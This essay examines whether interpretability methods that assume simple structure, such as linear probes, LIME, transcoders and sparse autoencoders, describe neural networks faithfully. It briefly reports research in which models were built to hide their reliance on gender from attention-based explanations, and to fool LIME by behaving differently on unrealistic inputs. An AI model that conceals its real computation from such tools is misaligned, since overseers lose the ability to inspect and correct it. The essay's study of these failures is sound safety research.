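# Can interpretability methods that assume simple structure describe complex neural networks faithfully?

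## How networks are described and what makes a description faithful

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up with, and interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. Researchers in its mechanistic branch examine the intermediate results of the calculation and change some of them to see how the output changes.

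Anyone with a copy of a network can record every weight and intermediate value, so lack of access isn't what makes networks hard to describe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty to complexity and remark that a map showing everything would have to be as big as the world. They were writing about a theory of training, but the remark also applies to descriptions of finished networks. Any description that a person can use leaves out most of the network, and researchers disagree about which simplifications keep the description accurate.

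### Layers and the running vector

A network computes in layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's outputs for a particular input are called its activations, and each one comes from a single unit called a neuron. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore gives 1,000 activations, which researchers mostly treat as a single point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

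The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Its layers add to this vector and never overwrite it. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole computation as a sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps. For a model with two layers it comes to:

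final vector = starting vector + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

The sum lets researchers study what each component contributed, but what a later component adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier ones added.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a word naming a colour. In the simplest case, one neuron would represent one feature. Barez and colleagues describe such a neuron, whose value is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing that value by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. For example, a neuron's value might be equally large for "blue" and for legal citations.

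For this reason researchers also look for features in directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. In some chat models, adding a particular vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to refuse a request, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a refusal direction doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there, or only in that form.

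A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with each feature read by projecting onto its direction. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU would set the two false readings to zero. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. So the scheme works well as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since every neuron would help represent several features. But it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were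 enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text contained A B earlier and has now reached A again. One head has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. The other head uses this record to find B and copy it.

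### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. (NLP is natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text.) *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) shows that an explanation can have one without the other. A copy of all the weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. If users were asked how they would have decided and then given their own reasons back as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the network.

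Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of that prediction. People can deliberately create such explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give very little attention weight to "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. A user who treated the attention weights as an explanation would have thought the model was unbiased.

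An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would be a good sign of a mistake, but the highlighted text would have played no part in the model's decisions. A strange explanation is also not necessarily unfaithful. If, according to an explanation, a film-review classifier relies on "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome", the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really work that way.

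Newer methods that describe activations in ordinary sentences have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description of a model deciding to soften bad news, which is easy to believe but could be false.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the full network is an approximation, so it will be inaccurate on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. They see little point in proving that one method after another isn't strictly faithful.

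### Faithful to what?

The weakest standard of faithfulness is that an explanation match the network's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires a match with the network's internal computation. To meet the stricter standard, an explanation must also predict intermediate values that are close to the network's actual activations at each layer, over some stated range of inputs.

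Two programs can sort a list correctly by different mechanisms. One repeatedly swaps neighbours, while the other splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Describing the merging program as a swapping program would get every output right but most of the intermediate lists wrong. This error is harmless for sorting because both programs work on every list. But researchers can compare a network's outputs with a description's only on a sample of inputs, and two mechanisms that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives this as a main reason to care about mechanism.

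Comparing an explanation with a network layer by layer may be wrong, since a network can spread one step over several layers or combine several steps in one. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) instead ask for a match part by part, whatever the parts are. The explanation of each part should be enough to reconstruct what that part does, to within a set tolerance.

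A description is faithful in the full sense when it matches the network's internal computation. Work on circuits often uses "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean a score for how well a circuit preserves the model's outputs when researchers replace the computation outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a circuit can score better than another of the same size even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. In the most striking cases, the worse circuit scored better than the one that a benchmark gives as the known mechanism.

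Scientists often also want an explanation to match the structure of the task. Someone who trains a network to predict how proteins fold hopes to learn about proteins. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation isn't enough for this. Accurate predictions show that the network's answers match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation shows how the network gets those answers. Even if both were perfect, they would not show how the world produces its outcomes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A faithful explanation of such a model has to include the fingers, so it would be a poor way to learn about fish. Oh and Jin accept that explanations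 can still suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that outside theory or experiment supports them.

### What the methods assume

A structural assumption is a condition on the network's form that a method needs in order to work. Five of them recur.

| Assumption | What has to be true of the network | A method that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Features are directions, and their strengths add | Linear probe: a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a weighted sum of activations |
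| Sparsity | Only a few features are active for any one input | Sparse autoencoder: a second, small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions |
| Decomposability into parts | Separate parts do separate jobs, and together they account for the whole | Circuit discovery: the ACDC algorithm, for example, removes the connections whose loss barely changes the output |
| Low dimension | Activations vary mainly along a few directions | Principal component analysis: it keeps the directions of greatest variation and drops the rest |
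| Short description | A compact account of the computation exists | Compressive refinement: it rearranges a model into simpler parts without changing what the model computes |

Methods differ in how strong a version of these assumptions they need. The weak version of the linearity claim is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version is false for some models. A linear probe can still work in those models, because it requires only that the one property it is meant to detect be linear. A sparse autoencoder is meant to account for the whole activation, so it needs something much closer to the strong version.

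Assumptions can also conflict. Principal component analysis can't return more directions than the layer has neurons, so it must miss many features if superposition is right. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason why researchers turned to sparse methods.

The demand for a short description is the most general of the five. Gauderis and colleagues, who propose compressive refinement, measure both the length of an explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's real behaviour from it. A copy of the weights needs no corrections but is very long. The researchers limit the length of the corrections and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

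Interpretability methods make simplifying assumptions for two reasons. The first is that search would be hopeless without them. A network with only 100 connections has about 10³⁰ subsets of connections, any of which might be the circuit, and real networks have vastly more. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that nobody can search all possible algorithms across all parts of a network, so researchers instead use methods with different assumptions. The second reason is that people have to read the result, and a sum of five directions is easier to read than a sum of five thousand.

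Neither reason is evidence that the network has the assumed form. Méloux and colleagues point to some independent support from pruning studies, which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. But these studies show only that a small subnetwork can perform the task, not that the full network performs it the same way.

### Omission, addition and rival explanations

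The most obvious way a description can fail is by leaving something out. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers might correctly find that one MLP retrieves facts about Paris but miss other components that do the same. Omission is fairly easy to measure when a method reconstructs activations. One measure is the average squared distance between the real activation and its reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance between the real activation and its mean. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means the reconstruction is no better than using the mean every time. Another way is to run the network on the reconstruction and see how much its performance drops. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers tried this on GPT-4 with a sparse dictionary of 16 million directions, and its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing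 power.

A description can also add something that the network doesn't contain. Olah gives a small example in a note he calls very preliminary. The network being explained only computes absolute values. For each input number x, it adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Olah then trained a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input using few active features. On ordinary random data, it recovered the two neurons per number almost exactly. He then made about 5% of the data copies of a single input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder then learned a feature that responds to that one input and produces the right answer for it.

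The network has no such feature and treats that input like any other. The sparsity assumption led to the extra feature, because an accurate description of the repeated input needs three active features and the memorised description needs only one. Both descriptions give about the same outputs on the training data, so comparing outputs would not reveal the difference.

A description can match a network's behaviour while omitting steps that the network takes and adding steps that it doesn't. For example, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes transcoders that leave out the intermediate steps of a chain and represent it as a sum of one-step shortcuts that the network lacks.

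Finally, many descriptions may fit a network equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate. They found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several consistent readings of what the neurons in a given circuit computed. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network. They found each one in several places, and both passed a strict causal test, in which changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Testing any one of these explanations alone would have produced a perfect score without revealing that others fit equally well.

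The problem also occurs in models larger than toy ones, though it can be milder there. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. When they varied how common the tokens were in the training data, the circuits had different connections. Yet connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds, more or less by chance, one of several interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism, though they did not test for differences at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

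Having several explanations is therefore not always a fault, since explanations at different levels of detail can all be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that a coarser level of detail gives a different interpretation of the same circuit. The XOR explanations cannot all be true, because they disagree at the same level of detail about which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

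## The argument that simple methods distort complex networks

The rival XOR circuits and the transcoder that memorised an input are cases where particular descriptions failed. Critics of interpretability conclude more broadly that methods assuming simple structure will distort any network whose real structure is more complex. Their argument needs four premises.

1. A method can return only descriptions of the kind it assumes.
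2. Trained networks contain structure of other kinds.
3. The scores that researchers use to accept a description do not reveal the mismatch.
4. The mismatch matters for the intended use of the description.

The argument that simple methods distort complex networks depends on three premises. The first is that networks lack the structure the methods assume, because otherwise the methods would suit them. The second is that the scores don't reveal the bad fit. If they did, researchers could discard the description. The third is that the mismatch matters for someone's purposes, because otherwise researchers could keep the description despite it.

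### A straight line through a curve

Suppose a network computes y = x², and a method can describe it only with a straight line. For inputs between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is y = x − 1/6, which accounts for 94% of the variation in y (R² = 0.94). Testing the line on more inputs from the same range would give the same R², so a researcher would probably accept it. But at x = 3, the line gives 2.83 and the network gives 9.

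The line is also wrong inside the range, in a way that R² doesn't measure. The curve's slope rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, so a small change in x has almost no effect near 0 and a large effect near 1. The line's slope is 1 everywhere, which matches the curve's average slope but shows none of this variation.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of method, because the same method applied to the same function can look excellent or useless depending on the inputs. Between −1 and 1, for example, the best-fitting line is flat and its R² is zero.

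An objection to premise 1 is that a simple vocabulary can still describe complicated things if the description is long enough. For example, four straight lines, one for each quarter of the range from 0 to 1, reach an R² of 0.9998. Olah similarly argues that many separate features might approximate a curved representation accurately. He thinks the extra length makes the description harder to understand, but this worries him less than a description with the wrong mechanism. However, the additional lines help only where there were data. Extending the last line to x = 3 gives 4.49, which is still only half the right answer.

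### Networks as complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, defends premise 2 by comparing networks with the weather, living things and human minds. In these complex systems, huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a network's reasoning to consist of specific steps that a human could grasp.

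They also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to describe faithfully. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, making a similar point in 2018: if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

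The size argument is strong against a short description of everything a model does, but much weaker against a short description of one behaviour, since a model may be large because it stores many fairly simple facts and skills. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression removes the wrong things. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and they think risks often arise in those cases.

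Their remaining evidence is the field's track record. In one example, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used sentences from another dataset. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Such failures are stronger evidence that the methods are poor than that the networks are complex, because a poor method would fail on a simple network too.

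Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped to develop. But representation engineering usually represents a concept such as honesty by a direction in activation space, so it also assumes linearity. They object to explaining a network from its small parts upwards, but this objection does not rule out simple descriptions at a higher level.

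Complex systems can also have simple parts. In *The architecture of complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that they usually consist of subsystems made of smaller subsystems, and he called such systems nearly decomposable. Some connections cut across the subsystems, but he hoped that these mattered less than the connections within them, so that studying the parts separately would give nearly the right answer. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, found this a little optimistic because the cross-cutting connections are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the same doubt, noting that in chaotic systems a small initial difference can greatly change the outcome. Transformers give some support to both sides, since their components' outputs add up but also depend nonlinearly on earlier outputs.

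Hendrycks and Hiscott cite biology as a reason to work from the top down, but it has also inspired the opposite advice. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how an organism's parts work together. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that networks should be easier to study than organisms, because researchers can record everything inside them and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer. One of Goodfire's examples is the finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. People can understand this structure, but it isn't the one assumed by methods that look only for single directions, and those methods would describe it badly.

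*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes how much smaller circuits have become. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Newer circuits explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons, but they come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. They show that a network can have simple circuits, but not whether ordinary networks do. Experiments on sparse autoencoders and on individual neurons have given conflicting results about how much of an ordinary network is simple.

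### Fitting a line around one input

A proxy is a simpler model that researchers study in place of the network. They can make a proxy more accurate by having it cover a narrower range of inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for this purpose. Because no linear model fits the whole network, LIME fits one to the network's behavior near a single input.

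For a text classifier, LIME starts by listing the words in the text, with a 1 for each word that is present. It deletes random sets of words, turning their 1s into 0s, and runs the classifier on each altered text. It then looks for a weight for each word, so that adding up the weights of the remaining words comes close to the classifier's output. The best weights are those that minimise

sum over altered texts of exp(−D²/σ²) × (classifier's output − sum of weights)²

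Here D is the distance between the altered text and the original, and σ sets how far away a text can be and still count. To keep the result readable, LIME lets only a fixed number of words have nonzero weights. A typical run uses 5,000 altered texts.

Such explanations can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be seen from its accuracy score.

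Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's assumptions can fail. If a model classified sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME could not explain this by listing patches of the image, because the sepia tone isn't in any one patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation matches the model on the altered inputs and showing users the result. This partly answers premise 3, because users could then see when the fit is bad.

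LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so even a perfect fit would not show how the classifier produces them. LIME also tests the classifier on altered texts that are unlike anything people write, and a model may treat these differently from real ones. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this difference. They changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features for realistic ones.

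### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early controlled demonstration of premise 3 in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They built proxies that matched a network on familiar inputs, then tested the proxies and the network on unfamiliar ones, much as one might test the straight line at x = 3.

They trained small transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to predict the next closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. One test set reused patterns of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types. Others had new patterns, or deeper nesting than the training data. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate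 on deeper nesting.

The networks seemed to work in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second looked back for the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth. To find it, an attention head compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors either by keeping only the directions along which they varied most, or by grouping them into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

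On familiar patterns, a proxy with only 4 of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the full network every time. On new patterns it deviated considerably, even though the full network still got almost everything right. The proxy tended to attend to positions an even distance from the right one, which suggests that it had kept whether a depth was odd or even, a prominent feature of the vectors, but lost some of the information about the exact depth. The distinction between odd and even was usually enough on familiar patterns.

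A third simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the network. The second layer gives almost all of its attention to one bracket, so the researchers built a proxy that gives that bracket all of its attention. This proxy matched the network well on both familiar and new patterns, but did slightly better than the network on deeper nesting. In some of those cases, the network had given the most attention to the correct bracket but too much to others, and the proxy corrected this by removing the attention to the others. Someone who relied on this proxy would have expected the network to succeed in cases where it fails. For safety, that is a worse mistake than the one made with the low-dimensional proxies, which predicted failures that didn't happen.

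Friedman and colleagues then tried a more realistic task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on functions in Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The proxies again matched the networks less well in the unfamiliar languages. The largest gap came from a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the text. When they cut its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, the proxy agreed with the network on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages. They counted only characters that the full network predicted correctly. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

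The gaps didn't appear in every test. Java code with deeper nesting caused no clear loss, perhaps because other clues in real code also indicate which bracket comes next. Another test, in which the network had to turn instructions into commands, also showed no clear loss. The network was about 99% accurate, even though the instructions used the verb "jump" in combinations it had never seen. Earlier work had found that networks that succeed at this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions learned from the training data would still suit it.

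Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that building the proxies from a wider set of examples might close some of the gaps. But it may not close all of them, because a feature can matter a great deal for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variation in a network's activations. A method that keeps only the largest directions would drop such a feature even if the examples contained it. The researchers used tiny networks and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in a large model with many simplified components.

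### What a score leaves out

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures directly how much of a network's behaviour a straight line captures. The linearity score is the R² of the best linear proxy for the network's outputs:

linearity score = 1 − (average squared difference between network and proxy) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Eshbaugh first checked the score on a network that had learned y = x·sin(x) for inputs from −4 to 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat, and the score was about zero.

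On data about medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, so the proxy summarized the network's outputs fairly well. But when Eshbaugh compared predictions with the real costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the proxy's was only 0.67. Even an ordinary linear model fitted without using the network reached 0.78, so the proxy had lost what made the network better than a linear model.

These figures need some caution because they may partly reflect an unusual network. If all the models used the same data, least squares implies that most of the network's remaining error was linear in the inputs, and training usually removes such error. The comparison also tests the proxy against real costs, not against the network's predictions.

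A second experiment, on Californian house prices, provides more evidence about premise 3. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and tested it separately on the lowest and highest 10%. In the low-income group the linearity score fell to 0.29, a warning to anyone who computed it there. In the high-income group it stayed at about 0.65, as in the middle group. Yet the proxy predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the high-income group. The score did not reflect this reversal. The result is somewhat like that of the bracket proxy, which also outperformed its network.

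A score can also compare slopes instead of outputs. For an image classifier, the slopes show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and researchers display them as a heatmap. Networks with ReLUs can react sharply to individual pixels, so the heatmaps look grainy. Several popular methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their heatmaps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that a smoothed heatmap describes a different, smoother function. They define the *explanation gap* as the squared difference between that function's slopes and the network's, added up over the data. The straight line through y = x² would score badly by this measure, despite its R² of 0.94.

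Researchers usually can't access the smoother function directly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from how much fine detail a method removes, measured by the heatmap's average spatial frequency. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the unsmoothed heatmaps scored 0.263 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered this only to 0.247, while GradCAM, another widely used method, lowered it to 0.133. The clearest heatmaps were therefore the furthest from the network's own slopes. The estimate is rough because two heatmaps could have equally fine detail but highlight different pixels.

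Changing the network before training can avoid the trade-off. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a smaller network with a smooth function in place of the ReLU, and its unsmoothed heatmaps scored 0.202, compared with 0.390 for the ReLU version. These heatmaps were simpler than any the smoothing methods produced for the ReLU network, and they had no explanation gap. This approach doesn't help people who need to explain an existing network.

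Olah suggests a similar remedy for transcoders. In his absolute-value example, he penalised the transcoder when its slopes differed from the network's, and the memorised feature disappeared. He doesn't recommend an exact match, because he expects superposition to blur a real network's slopes in ways an explanation doesn't need to reproduce.

### When a random explanation scores 98%

Some ways of scoring explanations are so flawed that they give meaningless explanations good scores. Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that explain an image classifier through concepts, such as car wheels or windows. Each concept is a direction in the network's last layer before the output, with a number for its importance to each class. To score such an explanation, researchers compute the network's answers from the concepts alone and compare them with the real answers. But the tools they used to compute those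 answers were sometimes far more complicated than the explanation. One method, C-SHAP, used a second neural network with about a million parameters.

Kumar and Ahuja tested these scores on explanations whose quality they already knew. The best possible explanation of the last layer is the layer's own weights. They compared this explanation with one whose importance numbers were random and one that was entirely random. They also proposed their own score, SURF, which multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results. The table shows how often the top class computed from each explanation matched the network's.

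| Explanation | C-SHAP's score | Score from ICE, another concept method | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct concepts, random importance | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importance | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP's score ranked the random explanation far above the perfect one, presumably because its second network could learn to make up for a bad explanation. ICE's score didn't use the importance numbers, so it couldn't show that they were random.

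SURF's 97.5% in the second row looks nearly as bad, because agreement on the top class is a weak test. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also measure how much probability one would have to move between classes to turn the explanation's answer into the network's. This was zero for the perfect explanation and 86% for the one with random importance numbers. The same weakness appeared when they tested seven published methods with five concepts per class. Explanations using ICE's concepts matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time but misplaced 63% of the probability. Sparse autoencoders did best, misplacing about 20%. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods was faithful, though their test covers only the final layer, where the network does compute a weighted sum. Deeper inside the network, using a linear score would itself assume something about the network's structure.

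Most of these mistakes would be detectable with better scores and unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one that is harder to detect. The team set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The team then trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can read from one layer and write to all later ones, on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that supplied the final answer directly, even though removing the second layer's only neuron from the real network destroys the answer.

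No further true-or-false input could have exposed the error, since the transcoder had already been given all of them, though a reader of the work suggested trying values between true and false. It is less certain whether this happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that handle each layer separately had similar numbers throughout. We would expect this if the early features were taking shortcuts, but nobody knows the true circuits well enough to check.

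According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. Premise 3 is therefore true of many commonly used scores, but not of every possible score.

### Whether the mismatch matters

The straight line is good enough for someone who needs only rough values of x² between 0 and 1, but people disagree about how many uses of interpretability need only a rough approximation. One reader of the cross-layer transcoder work cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The team replied that a circuit showing the wrong procedure would be unfaithful even if all its predictions were right. They want to know whether a model that gives the right answer has calculated it or remembered it, and they can't learn that from a transcoder that turns calculations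 into lookup tables.

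## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that are not single directions

The transcoder that turned a calculation into a lookup table is one of a family of sparse methods. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers have found that networks represent some concepts as circles and other shapes, not as single directions, so SAEs are a good test case for what a method returns when a network contains structure the method doesn't assume.

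### What an SAE assumes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the numbers in W, D, b and c, while g is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the whole collection a dictionary. Training minimises this loss, added up over many activations:

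‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, typically by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Most of the structural assumptions appear in these formulas. The decoder only adds directions together, which assumes linearity. Strengths can't be negative, so "hot" and "cold" need separate directions, even if the network puts them at opposite ends of one line. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, which makes sense if the superposition hypothesis is right, though some researchers dispute it. The penalty assumes sparsity. The error term, like principal component analysis, favours features that change the activation a lot.

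The encoder's assumption is harder to see. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that popular choices of g are projections, or combinations of them. A projection takes the list of weighted sums Wx + b and returns the nearest list in some allowed set. Here is what three popular encoders do to the weighted sums (3, 2, 0.5, −1):

| Encoder | Rule | Result | What it assumes about concepts |
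|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative strengths | (3, 2, 0.5, 0) | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | No strengths below a threshold (here 1) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | The same as for ReLU |
| TopK | Only the k largest strengths (here k = 1) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a concept's small activations lie among those of other concepts, such a feature cannot activate on all of them without also activating on some of the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the largest values, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features. This allows more complicated boundaries, but which features are kept depends mainly on the activation's direction and much less on its size. Because k is fixed, TopK also uses as many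 features for a concept that varies in two dimensions as for one that varies in fifty.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data. They made clusters of points in a plane, some near the centre and some further out, each standing for a concept. They scored the features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every point in a cluster and nowhere else. A feature that was active on the whole cluster and on twice as many other points would score 0.5. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for an outer cluster but never got above 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

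They then made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied in. The other encoders used more features for clusters that varied in more dimensions, and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

### An encoder that measures distance

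Hindupur and colleagues designed the SpaDE encoder to relax both assumptions. It measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points, called prototypes, and gives the nearest ones strengths that add up to 1. With a scaling factor of 1, prototypes at squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 get strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the squared distances are 0.1, 2 and 3, the nearest prototype gets a strength of 1 and the others get 0. The number of active features can therefore vary, and a feature can cover a closed patch around its prototype. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. With the right settings, the number of features it used for each of the five clusters almost exactly matched that cluster's number of dimensions.

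It also did well on real activations, at least on a small scale. In two-layer transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, its best features picked out parts of speech perfectly, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU SAE features scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, its features were the purest for all ten image classes and perfect for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

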